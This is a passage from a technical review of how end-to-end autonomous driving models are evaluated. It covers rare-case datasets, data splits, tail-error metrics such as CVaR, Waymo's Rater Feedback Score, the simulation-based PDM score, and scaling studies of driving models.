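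The comparison used the same prompt for every dataset, so it supports the claim that WOD-E2E has more scenes that Gemini rates as unusual, but it doesn't measure how rare those scenes are. The prompt defined its levels of rarity partly by complexity and risk, so an everyday rush-hour junction could get a higher rarity score than a donkey beside an empty road. The front camera also doesn't show events behind the car, such as an approaching ambulance. Gemini had helped to find the "spotlight" scenes, so its ratings weren't fully independent.

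One could check the scores by having the same model score images whose classes have known frequencies, such as those in SearchAD, and seeing whether the scores rise as the frequencies fall. Without such a check, the 0.03% is better evidence of rarity than the scores, because it at least comes from counting miles.

### A lower bar in nuReasoning

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a larger role. The dataset contains 20,000 clips from test cars of Motional, a robotaxi developer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, again using the front camera, graded more than 100,000 candidate clips from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed those that scored at least 5 and confirmed 81.72% of them.

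A clip qualifies only if something unusual changed what the car did, for instance by making it brake, yield or change lanes. A donkey grazing beside the road wouldn't count if the car drove past it normally. Unlike a count of rare objects, this criterion ties rarity to driving decisions. But it tends to exclude cases in which the driver should have reacted and didn't, and some of those may be the most dangerous in the logs.

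The experts' 82% isn't directly comparable with the 30% of Waymo's reviewers, because the two groups applied different standards. On Motional's scale, clips graded 5 or 6 involve a clear adjustment, such as slowing or yielding, but no near-conflict, and 81.3% of the final clips fall in that range. Motional's announcement, *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026), describes the dataset as 105 hours chosen from 10,000 hours of human driving, or about 1%. Waymo kept 0.03% of its miles. Hours and miles aren't quite equivalent measures, but a thirtyfold gap suggests that Motional's tail starts much nearer the centre.

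Work zones make up a large share of the clips, partly because they are frequent in the logs. When Huang and colleagues limited them to 20% of the training data, their model's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1 out of 100. The limit also reduced the amount of data, so the drop may have come from having fewer clips rather than a smaller share of work zones. The paper lists Boston among the four cities the clips come from, but the announcement lists Singapore instead. This matters because Singapore drives on the left.

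### What the filters miss

The shares that reviewers confirmed measure how much of the selected footage was worth keeping, but not how many rare cases the filters missed. Measuring that requires a completely searched collection such as SearchAD, for which annotators inspected all 423,798 images from eleven public driving datasets. At more than a minute per image, this took over 7,000 hours, spread over eight months. Embacher and colleagues avoided automatic pre-selection because it can drop the hardest examples, and recovering them would require labelling the discarded images again.

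The team then tested models that rank images by how well they match a text description or five example pictures. If a class appeared in 100 images, the best model's first 100 results from a text search would contain about 18 of them on average. When searching by example pictures, the same models found at most about 11 without further training. One of them found about 14 after further training on SearchAD, and about 16 when it instead examined likely object regions one by one. A search for cows also returned road signs with a cow on them, and a search for medical staff returned medical vehicles.

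Small objects were much harder to find. The main score in SearchAD is average precision, which is 100% when all the relevant images rank first. BLIP2, one of the weaker models, scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. Small objects are often distant, and a car should detect them while it still has time to react. Searching a fleet's video may be somewhat easier than searching single images, since an object that is tiny in one frame can be large a few seconds later.

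For logs that are not fully labelled, engineers can inspect a random sample of the rejected footage, but the sample has to be very large. If reviewers check 10,000 rejected segments and find no rare cases, they can be 95% confident that rare cases make up less than 0.03% of the rejected footage. That limit is about as large as the share of rare cases that Waymo found, so the filters could still have missed half of the rare cases.

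Hazards that nobody thought to name are even harder to find. Mostipak gives the example of a person wearing a rubbish bag in the rain, for whom no dataset has a class. WOD-E2E and nuReasoning each have a category for other scenarios, and SearchAD has catch-all classes for unlisted animals, vehicles and objects, but these categories and classes depend on someone noticing that a scene is unusual. Searching with an example image doesn't require a name, so one image of the person in the rubbish bag could help find similar ones. Someone still has to find the first image, and incident reports from vehicles in service are one place to look.

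### Splitting the data

After reviewers accept the cases, engineers split them into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of a model, and a test set for the final measurement.

| Dataset | Unit | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 20-second segment | 2,037 | 479 | 1,505 |
| nuReasoning | 20-second clip | 17,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| SearchAD | image | 344,966 (with validation) | | 78,832 |

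The worst mistake is to assign single frames to the training and test sets at random. At ten frames per second, neighbouring images are almost identical. If 80% of the frames go into training, 96% of the test frames are a tenth of a second from a training frame. A model can then score well by memorising the training images.

Keeping each clip on one side of the split removes most of these duplicates, but two cars from the same fleet may pass the same roadworks on the same morning. Huang and colleagues balanced their split by scenario type and difficulty, which doesn't by itself keep both passes on the same side. Splitting by place is safer. Waymo includes several cities only in the test set, so their streets don't appear in its training data. But a low score in those cities may reflect unfamiliar streets as much as rare situations. SearchAD keeps the splits of its eleven source datasets,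 so any leaks in those splits remain.

Near-duplicates within a test set make a class look better covered than it is. For example, fifty images of wheelchairs from five video sequences are closer to five independent cases than to fifty.

### Classes with too few cases

Only 0.4% of nuReasoning's clips are in the highest difficulty range, where a collision is imminent or the hazard is highly unusual. Since the split preserves these proportions, the test set should contain about four such clips. A model that fails in one in ten such situations would pass all four about two-thirds of the time.

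In SearchAD's validation set, the firefighter class seems to consist of a single image. With one relevant image, average precision is 1 divided by that image's position in the ranking. Three models ranked it first and scored 100%, while NACLIP ranked it 30th and scored 3.33%. The overall result is the mean over 90 classes, so ranking this image 30th instead of first lowered NACLIP's result by about 1.1 percentage points, to 9.42%. BLIP2 scored 10.14%. If NACLIP had ranked the image first, it would have scored about 10.5% and beaten BLIP2, as it did on the larger test set.

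Merging small classes gives steadier numbers but hides differences within the merged class. The alternative is to keep the classes separate, report the number of cases next to each result, and make no claims about classes with only a handful of cases.

### Public test sets

A test set also loses value as developers use it. Waymo published the raters' grades for the 479 validation segments but kept those for the test segments hidden. Poutine, a model submitted to Waymo's public challenge, was trained with the RFS as its reward. It presumably learned from the validation grades, since only those are public, and its validation score would then be a poor measure of how it handles new cases. This isn't improper, but it means that only the hidden test set can measure the model's performance fairly.

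Hidden answers don't fully solve the problem, because developers can submit many versions and keep the best. Suppose twenty equally good models each have an independent 10% chance of failing any one of the 50 test cases in a scenario class. A model would fail five cases on average, but the best of the twenty would typically fail only one or two, giving it an apparent failure rate of 2% to 4% that is mostly due to luck. Organisers can reduce this effect by limiting submissions and by testing the winner once on cases that nobody has used.

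## Measuring centre and tail error

Scoring a model on a test set takes two steps: a formula gives each case an error or a score, and a summary then reduces hundreds of these values to one or a few numbers. Either step can hide a dangerous failure. The effect of the summary is easiest to see with plain distances.

### Twenty errors and six summaries

Suppose two models each plan a path in the same 20 situations, and we measure the error of each path by its ADE. Model A has 18 errors of 0.3 m, one of 2 m and one of 6 m. Model B has 18 errors of 0.6 m, one of 1.5 m and one of 2.5 m.

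| Summary | Model A | Model B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 m | 0.74 m | Whether the total comes from many small errors or a few large ones |
| Median | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | How large the errors in the worse half are |
| 90% quantile | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | How large the two biggest errors are |
| 95% quantile | 2.0 m | 1.5 m | How large the biggest error is |
| Worst-10% CVaR | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | The other eighteen errors |
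| Largest error | 6.0 m | 2.5 m | The other nineteen errors |

Model A has a slightly lower mean error than model B, but its worst-10% CVaR, here the average of the two largest errors, is twice as high. A's 90% quantile is lower than B's and its 95% quantile is higher, because the 90% quantile of twenty errors is the eighteenth smallest, which is still an ordinary error. Quantiles also ignore the size of any errors beyond them. If A's largest error grew from 6 m to 60 m, its 95% quantile would stay at 2.0 m, while its CVaR would rise to 31 m.

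We can't tell from these numbers which model is safer. Suppose all the errors are sideways and the car has 1 m to spare on each side of its lane. Both models then leave the lane in two of the 20 situations, and the harm depends on what is outside the lane. If the car has only 0.5 m to spare, model B leaves the lane in all 20.

CVaR also measures the tail of the errors, which may overlap little with the tail of the inputs. If rare situations make up 0.03% of a recording, they can make up at most 0.3% of its worst tenth, and the rest is ordinary driving. On a test set of rare cases, such as WOD-E2E, CVaR does describe rare situations. Faulty recordings and wrong labels also tend to produce large errors, so it helps to look through the cases behind a bad CVaR before drawing conclusions from it.

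### CVaR at every percentile

The choice of the worst 10%, rather than 5% or 20%, is arbitrary. Glassner and colleagues, who recommend CVaR as an evaluation measure, avoid this choice by plotting CVaR at every percentile. The curve's height at percentile p is the mean of all errors above that percentile, so the curve starts at the ordinary mean on the left and climbs towards the largest error on the right. The curves for the two models above pass through these points.

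| Percentile | Errors in the average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 20 | 0.67 m | 0.74 m |
| 50 | Largest 10 | 1.04 m | 0.88 m |
| 75 | Largest 5 | 1.78 m | 1.16 m |
| 90 | Largest 2 | 4.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 95 | Largest 1 | 6.00 m | 2.50 m |

The curves cross at about the 23rd percentile. Model B is better for any worst share smaller than about 77%, and A is better for larger shares. If one curve lay below the other everywhere, its model would be better for every share.

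Every point on the curve includes the largest errors, so the left side of such a plot does not show the easy cases alone. Model A starts lower because its eighteen ordinary errors total 5.4 m less than the other model's, while its two large errors total only 4 m more. Glassner and colleagues plotted the curves for two versions of a motorway-driving network, one trained on the average loss and one trained further on its largest losses. The second version's curve was higher on the left and lower on the right. They describe this as a moderate decline on the easier cases, but the higher starting point means that the overall mean error also rose, so the errors on the ordinary cases grew by more in total than the errors on the hard cases shrank. Plotting the quantiles next to the CVaR curve would show directly where one model's errors are larger than the other's.

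The right end of the curve is computed from very few cases. With the 479 validation segments of WOD-E2E, the point at the 99th percentile is the average of about five segments.

### Errors by scenario class

To see which situations to work on, engineers need the average error for each scenario class, which CVaR doesn't provide. The highest of these averages is the worst-class error, and it depends on how they define the classes. If the 20 situations form two classes of ten, with one of the large errors in each, the models nearly tie, with worst-class errors of 0.87 m for model A and 0.79 m for model B. If both large errors fall in a class of two, the worst-class errors are 4.0 m and 2.0 m. Improvements in the other classes don't change the worst-class error, and a small class can have the highest average because of one unlucky case.

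One compromise is to average the class averages. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules of its public challenge, ranks models by their RFS averaged over the 11 scenario types. A type with 20 segments then counts as much as a type with 200, so small types still affect the score. But the score doesn't reflect how often each type occurs on the road, so it can't replace an estimate of expected harm.

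Few papers report results by class for rare manoeuvres, but *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives some for nuScenes. RoCA adds a learned library of driving patterns, each paired with a recorded path, to an existing end-to-end model. It compares the current scene with these patterns and infers a path from the closest ones. Engineers can use this path as an extra target when they train the original model, or have the car follow it directly, which takes more computation. The table shows the mean distance in metres from the recorded path over three seconds for two models, each trained with and without RoCA.

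| Model | All validation samples | Turns | Resuming from a stop | Overtaking | Three-point turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-T | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| VAD-T, trained with RoCA | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| SparseDrive-S | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SparseDrive-S, trained with RoCA | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

SparseDrive-S's average error fell by 39% when resuming from a stop but by only 3% overall, so the overall average obscures the larger improvement. A single average over the three rare manoeuvres would also obscure it, because errors in overtaking and three-point turns fell by only 6% to 10%. The original VAD-T's error when resuming from a stop is almost twice its overall error, while the original SparseDrive-S does about as well there as elsewhere, possibly because it also receives the car's own speed and motion. An error in metres can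 look small even when it is large relative to the distance travelled. A car that pulls away gently covers only about 7 m in three seconds, so an error of 0.67 m is about a tenth of its path.

Yasarla and colleagues leave collision rates out of the results for rare manoeuvres because the samples are too few. This is sensible, since VAD-T's collision rate over the full validation set is 0.39%. At that rate, a manoeuvre with 100 samples would produce less than one collision on average, and a result of zero or two would mean little. But the only remaining evidence about these manoeuvres is the distance to a recorded path, which is a weak measure of safety.

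### One recording, several right answers

Suppose a van has stopped in the lane, and the recorded driver waits 3 m behind it. One model plans to pass the van at 6 m/s through an empty oncoming lane, and its ADE over five seconds is about 16 m. Another model creeps forward at 0.8 m/s and hits the van after almost four seconds, but its ADE is only about 2 m. The model that hits the van therefore gets the better score. This problem affects the tail more than lane following, because rare situations often allow several good responses, such as waiting, passing on either side or pulling over.

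The opposite problem occurs in the centre, where copying the recent past is often enough. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name, about 75% of nuScenes scenes involve trivial straight driving. AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own motion and no camera images, matched the best published distance errors on that dataset. In a comparison by Yasarla and colleagues, distance error barely separates it from PARA-Drive, a camera-based model. Over all validation samples, both have a mean distance error of 0.66 m, and their collision rates are 0.28% and 0.26%. On the 689 samples in which the car has to turn, the distance errors are still close, at 1.13 m and 1.08 m, but the collision rates are 1.40% for AD-MLP and 0.24% for PARA-Drive, or roughly ten plans against two.

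### How the Rater Feedback Score works

Waymo's RFS compares a plan with three paths that people have graded, rather than with the one path a driver took. A motion-prediction model first generates up to 64 possible paths from the critical moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then picks a varied set, usually fewer than twelve. Raters choose three of these, and at least one must show good driving.

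Xu and colleagues' raters start each path at 10 points. They deduct 2 points for a violation of safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency, and they can deduct more when several violations occur together. A path with a single safety violation therefore normally scores 8, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and makes poor progress. A crash will often lose more points because it also involves a late reaction or an illegal move, but the grades still measure general driving quality and don't scale with harm.

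The score then compares the model's plan with each graded path at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Around the graded position lies a trust region, a rectangle within which the plan receives the full grade. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, it extends 1.0 m to each side and 4.0 m forwards and backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m at 5 seconds. The region is longer than it is wide because, as Waymo explains, depth is hard to judge from camera images. At lower speeds v, a factor shrinks both dimensions:

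scale(v) = 0.5 for v below 1.4 m/s,
scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (v − 1.4)/9.6 for v from 1.4 to 11 m/s.

Outside the region the score decays. Let Δ_lat and Δ_lng be the sideways and lengthwise distances between the plan and the graded position, and let τ_lat and τ_lng be the scaled limits. With r as the larger of Δ_lat/τ_lat and Δ_lng/τ_lng, a path with grade s gives the plan

s · 0.1^max(r − 1, 0).

A plan on the edge of the region has r = 1 and keeps the full grade, and a plan at twice the limit keeps a tenth of it. The formula from Xu and colleagues takes the highest result over the three graded paths at each moment, averages the two moments, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

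Suppose a box lies in the lane and the car approaches at 6.2 m/s. The scale factor is 0.5 + 0.5 · 4.8/9.6 = 0.75, so the limits are 0.75 m and 3.0 m at 3 seconds, and 1.35 m and 5.4 m at 5 seconds. The raters scored steering left around the box 9, stopping in front of it 6, and swerving right onto the verge 3. The model also steers left, but less far.

At 3 seconds the plan is 0.6 m to the side of the best path and 2 m behind it. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.67. Both are below 1, so the plan gets the full 9. At 5 seconds it is 1.62 m to the side and 3 m behind, so the ratios are 1.2 and 0.56, and this path gives a score of 9 · 0.1^0.2 = 5.7. The plan is also 12 m beyond the stopping path, and 12/5.4 = 2.22, so that path gives 6 · 0.1^1.22 = 0.4. The swerve to the right is 3.4 m away and gives 0.1. The highest of these three scores is 5.7, so the RFS is the average of 9 and 5.7, or about 7.3.

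### Where the score can mislead

The trust regions are wide enough to contain a collision. Suppose a car travels at 11 m/s and the path graded 10 stops 5 m short of a pedestrian. A plan that brakes slightly later may be 3 m farther along at 3 seconds and 6 m farther at 5 seconds, so it hits the pedestrian and still scores 10. Raters may have given a low grade to a very similar path that also hits the pedestrian, but the formula in the paper uses only the highest result. Waymo's challenge rules instead match a plan with the closest graded path, so this plan would get a low score. The two rules agree for most plans, but anyone who reports an RFS should state which one they used.

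The floor hides how bad the worst plans are. A plan that strays 40% beyond the limits around a path graded 10 already scores 4, and further error does not lower the score. Xu and colleagues show a model that turned right where all three graded paths turned left, and another that drove straight on where all three turned right. Both received 4. A plan that ran over a pedestrian would also receive 4, as would a sensible manoeuvre that resembled none of the three paths. The last case is the single-recording problem again, though it should occur less often with three paths than with one.

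Like any mean, the mean RFS can also hide a few bad scenes. Suppose one model scores 8.5 in 90 scenes and 4 in the other ten, while another scores 8.0 in all 100. The averages are 8.05 and 8.0, so the model with ten complete misses ranks higher. CVaR helps less than usual because the floor limits it too. Once a tenth of all scenes score 4, the mean of the worst tenth is 4 and can't get worse. The share of scenes at the floor is better to report alongside the mean, and engineers should look at those scenes one by one.

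On Waymo's leaderboard, the six models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail score between 7.54 and 7.99. A gap of 0.44 points could mean that the higher-scoring model drives slightly better in every scene, or that it avoids a complete miss in one scene out of ten.

### Evidence for the score

Xu and colleagues tested the RFS in Waymax, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. They made the car follow the graded paths while the other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, progress, and driving off the road, off the route or in the wrong direction. The path with the highest RFS was also the best by these closed-loop measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest ADE. Picking one of three paths at random would be right a third of the time, so ADE is better than chance but much less informative than the RFS.

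Xu and colleagues conclude that the RFS is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety, which is more than this test can show. The car followed the graded paths, so the result mostly confirms that the raters' grades agree with the simulator. A model's own plan usually lies between or beside those paths, where the score depends on the trust regions and the decay, which the experiment didn't test. The car also stuck to its path, so small errors couldn't build up. The simulator's score depended partly on whether a path left the road, a rule that Xu and colleagues consider unreliable in emergencies.

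Versions of one baseline model provide a smaller piece of evidence. Their score on an internal test set rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on WOD-E2E, to 7.30 with several cameras instead of one, and to 7.39 when the model generated several plans before answering. These gains fit the expectation that all three changes help in rare scenes, but they are small, and a higher average doesn't prove that the driving became safer.

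Xu and colleagues found only a weak link between RFS and ADE across 19 leaderboard submissions. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 m, but a much lower RFS than most. HMVLM, which is built on a language model, had a worse ADE than many others but an RFS near the top. A team that chose its model by ADE could therefore choose one that human raters would rate poorly. The weak link shows that the two scores measure different things, but only the comparison with closed-loop results is evidence of which is better.

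### Simulating the plan for four seconds

Another way to avoid comparing a plan with one recording is to check what would happen if the car followed it. The benchmark in *NAVSIM* does this with the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model. The driving model receives real sensor data once and plans a path for four seconds. A simple vehicle simulation then follows that path on a map, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score for the frame is

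PDM = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it stays within it. EP is the car's progress as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays above a limit, and C is 1 if acceleration and its rate of change stay within comfortable limits. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a frame in which the car causes a collision with a cyclist scores 0, however much progress the car makes. Good progress in other frames can still offset that 0, since the final score is an average over frames.

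In the original benchmark, the plan never changes the model's next input, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, classes it as an open-loop test with simulation-based measures. A later version adds a second stage, with synthetic images that depend on where the first plan took the car. It also extends the score to cover traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. The planning score for nuReasoning follows the same general design.

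Ordinary driving can greatly inflate a model's average score. On unfiltered data, a rule that simply holds speed and direction scored 79% of the maximum, against 91% for human drivers. *NAVSIM* then removed the frames in which this rule scored above 0.8 and those in which the human driver scored below 0.8. On the remaining frames, the rule scored 22% and human drivers 95%.

Xu and colleagues object to using this score for rare situations. It needs labels for the positions and later movements of all obstacles. It gives 0 to a car that leaves the road, even when swerving partly onto the verge is the right response. They also argue that it gives too much weight to progress and comfort when a car has to avoid, say, a falling scooter.

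The complaint about comfort is the weakest of these, because an uncomfortable swerve that avoids the scooter loses at most 2 of the 12 points, while hitting its rider scores 0 even if the ride is comfortable. The objection about leaving the road is stronger, and the benchmark's filter makes the problem worse. If the human driver had to leave the road, the human path scores 0 and the filter removes the scene from the test. The extended score drops a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule, which helps if that driver also swerved. The benchmark still needs labelled obstacles, which matters most for the unusual objects that a tail test should contain.

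### Do these scores predict driving?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop results with results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator where other vehicles react. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The paper uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

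The distance to the recorded path had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score over seven models. A smaller distance should go with a higher driving score, so a negative correlation is expected, but one this weak could easily be chance. The model with the smallest distance had the second-lowest driving score. The PDM score had a much stronger correlation of 0.90 over eight models. However, these models came from several years of research and probably differ so much in general quality that many sensible scores would rank them similarly.

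Taken separately, the parts of the PDM score correlated less strongly with the driving score than the whole did. The correlation was 0.83 for progress and only 0.45 for collision avoidance. All eight models scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collision avoidance, a range too narrow to show how much collisions matter. SafeDrive had the best collision result and the third-best PDM score, but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That is doubtful because, by their own account, slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules used in this comparison.

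Aich and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, ranking models that resemble each other. They took TransFuser, a model that combines camera and lidar data, and made 82 variants with different image networks, sensors, training lengths and amounts of random disturbance. Each variant drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 km. The team also scored the variants on recorded data and calculated how well those scores correlated with their driving scores.

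They explain the failure of recorded errors to predict collisions by problems familiar from earlier sections: recordings contain few dangerous moments, equal errors can have unequal consequences, and errors build up in closed-loop driving. Their remedy addresses the shortage of dangerous moments by giving more weight to frames in which the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same frame, each time with a random part of it switched off. The variance uᵢ of the outputs is small if the answer hardly changes and large if it depends on which part is missing. In the notation used earlier for the expected loss, the uncertainty-weighted error is

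UWE = Σₜ βₜ · (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ^γ · ℓₜ( F(oᵢ), aᵢ ),

where each ℓₜ is an ordinary error such as the absolute or squared difference, βₜ is its weight, and γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. With γ = 1, a frame with a variance of 0.09 counts nine times as much as a frame with a variance of 0.01. The method needs no labelled obstacles and no map.

| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score |
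|---|---|
| Share of frames with steering in the wrong band (left, straight or right) | 0.22 |
| Share of frames with a steering error above 10% of the driver's angle | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, with variance across separately trained networks | 0.80 |

The two steering measures came from Codevilla and colleagues, who found them more useful than plain squared error in a much simpler simulated town. In the new test, the best of the earlier measures reached about 0.61. The PDM score also did worse than the uncertainty-weighted error, and worse than it had in the simulator its developers designed it for. This result is consistent with the 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found if the score can separate very different models but not closely related ones.

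A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation in driving score, and 0.80 for about two-thirds. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic if the team tuned βₜ and γ on the same 82 variants. Letting each model supply its own weights is also risky, because a confidently wrong model gives its worst errors little weight. When Aich and colleagues took the weights from one fixed model instead, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.73, depending on how long that model had trained. So the weights seem to work mainly by picking out frames that are difficult for most models. Fixed weights also make the comparison fairer, since every model's errors are then weighted the same way.

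The two real-world tests used small vehicles. In one, a small wheeled robot drove on a level floor past traffic lights and moving toys. Uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with each of the five measures of driving. In the other, a converted radio-controlled car drove longer routes across a pedestrian plaza with uneven ground. Uncertainty-weighted error best predicted whether the car completed its route, but the plain average error in steering and throttle better predicted the driving score. Aich and colleagues leave tests on full-sized vehicles in city traffic to future work.

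## Reducing errors in ordinary driving, and how far more data reaches

Drifting in a lane and braking late behind a queue are errors in situations for which recordings are plentiful. Engineers can usually reduce such errors with more data and larger networks, provided that the output format and the steering don't add errors of their own. Whether this also works for a fallen rider or a flooded road depends on how quickly a network learns from situations that rarely appear in its training data.

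### Outputs that keep left and right apart

When half of the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, squared error rewards the path between them. A mixture output removes that reward. The network gives K candidate actions for each scene x, and the probability density of an action y is

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ),

where N is the normal distribution, πₖ is the probability of candidate k, μₖ is its centre and Σₖ is its spread. Training minimises −log p(y*), where y* is the action that the driver took. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, use six candidates in a small imitation model.

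If drivers swerve exactly 2 m to either side, a mixture of two equal candidates at those positions, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, has a loss of 0.41. The best single normal distribution is centred straight ahead and has a loss of 2.11. The mixture gives almost no probability to hitting the obstacle.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, gets the same effect in another way. Its model picks each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model picks the next word. Repeated sampling produces different complete paths, some going left and some right.

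The car still has to follow one path, and a poor rule for choosing it can bring back the average of the possible paths. In their closed-loop tests, Baniodeh and colleagues sample 128 paths and choose the one with the smallest mean distance to all the others, adjusted for progress. For example, 63 paths might pass 2 m to the left of an obstacle, 63 might pass 2 m to the right, and two might run straight into it. If all make equal progress, the left and right paths have a mean distance of 2.00 m and the straight ones 1.97 m, so the rule chooses a straight path. A well-trained model should rarely produce paths into an obstacle, but it is safer to group the samples by manoeuvre and then choose the most likely group.

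### Extra tasks and a feedback controller

A recorded path supplies only a few numbers per frame for training a network with millions of parameters, so engineers often add auxiliary tasks, such as locating vehicles and lane lines, and train the network on a weighted sum of the losses. This helps most in ordinary traffic, where nearly every frame contains vehicles and lanes to learn from. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) adds world modelling, in which the network also learns from the recordings themselves, without human labels. It reports that this extra signal increases the gains from more driving data.

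Driving models can also learn from other road users. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around Waymo's cars, then tested them on the cars' own movements. Ten observed miles were about as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstration by Waymo's drivers. The same cars recorded all the data, so footage from other sources could be less useful per mile.

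A feedback controller can limit the effect of small, steady steering errors. At 20 m/s, an uncorrected constant error of 0.1 degrees at the road wheels moves a typical car about 1.1 m sideways in three seconds. If a controller steers back by one degree for each metre the car is from the planned path, with enough damping to prevent swaying, the car settles about 10 cm from the path, where the correction cancels the error. But the controller doesn't correct errors in the path itself, so if the network plans a path through a parked van, the car will follow that path and hit the van.

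### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how much a driving model improves with more data and computing alone. Their recordings come from human safety drivers and total about 500,000 hours according to the abstract, or 447,000 according to the paper's data table. The model takes in a map, the traffic lights and five seconds of tracked movement, but no camera images, and jointly predicts the movement of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

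The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven compute budgets. Within one budget, a larger model can process fewer examples. A model that is too small can't represent the data well, and one that is too large stops training too early, so the loss is lowest somewhere between them. Repeating this for every budget C gave the best number of parameters N and the best number of examples D:

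N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44.

If compute grows tenfold, the best model therefore grows about 4.3-fold and the number of examples about 2.8-fold. The study describes this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as data, which is the ratio of the exponents. The exponents have margins of ±0.08 and ±0.06, so this ratio is fairly uncertain. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at equal rates, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later attempt to replicate their work.

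At the same compute budget, the best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this is partly because straight driving dominates the recordings, so a model needs many examples to cover the less common manoeuvres.

The loss at the best model size followed a power law plus a constant,

L(C) = a·C^b + L∞,

where b is negative. As C grows, the first term shrinks and the loss approaches L∞. The constant may reflect real unpredictability, since nobody can know which way another driver will turn. It may also come from repeated or overlapping examples, or from what the simplified inputs leave out. If the inputs are the cause, even unlimited compute wouldn't remove the error.

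For the closed-loop test, the team briefly trained each model further to follow a route, then ran it in 30-second simulations with some recorded and some reactive road users. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made far more or far less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as compute grew. The scenarios were chosen to be interesting and varied, so the improvement wasn't limited to empty roads. However, a collision and an overcautious drive count equally as failures, and the team doesn't report collisions separately or break down the results by scenario class. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets span too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

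Open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together here, unlike in many comparisons of driving models, probably because these models differ mainly in scale. The 82 TransFuser variants in the previous section also shared a basic design, but they differed in sensors and image networks.

Other driving studies find similar trends. According to *DriveVLA-W0*, Naumann and colleagues found that multiplying the training data by a given factor improved performance by roughly the same amount each time, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted power laws to models that generate driving video and predicted the loss of a much larger model to within 3.6%. The prediction is impressive, but a model that generates good video may still plan unsafely.

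### Scaling by type of case

Jeon and colleagues come closer to addressing rare cases, because they fit separate power laws for straight driving, turns, reversing and an uncategorised remainder. They trained an imitation model on 100 to 80,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion data, after removing scenes with traffic lights or overpasses. Each result below is the mean of three training runs, tested in closed loop on unseen scenes.

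| Training scenes | Vehicle collision rate | Off-road rate | Progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 35.2% | 56.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 74.8% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 80.9% |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% | 81.3% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the first 10,000 scenes. More data might still have helped if the model had grown too, but it stayed at 1.4 million parameters throughout, whereas Waymo's study enlarged the model along with the data. The training method also mattered. A model of similar size trained by reinforcement learning in simulation reached a collision rate of 2.3% and 98.6% progress with 10,000 scenes.

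Reversing accounts for less than 1% of the trajectories, and its results varied widely between runs. With 5,000 or more training scenes, the model had no collisions while reversing, but this is weak evidence of rapid progress in the tail because there were few tests. The validation set contains about 69,000 trajectories, so at most about 690 involve reversing. Zero collisions in 690 attempts is compatible with a true collision rate of about 0.4%, and zero in 100 is compatible with a rate of 3%. The plots also leave out zero values, so the fitted curve for reversing reflects only the amounts of training data at which collisions still happened. Reversing may also be easy, since cars usually do it slowly.

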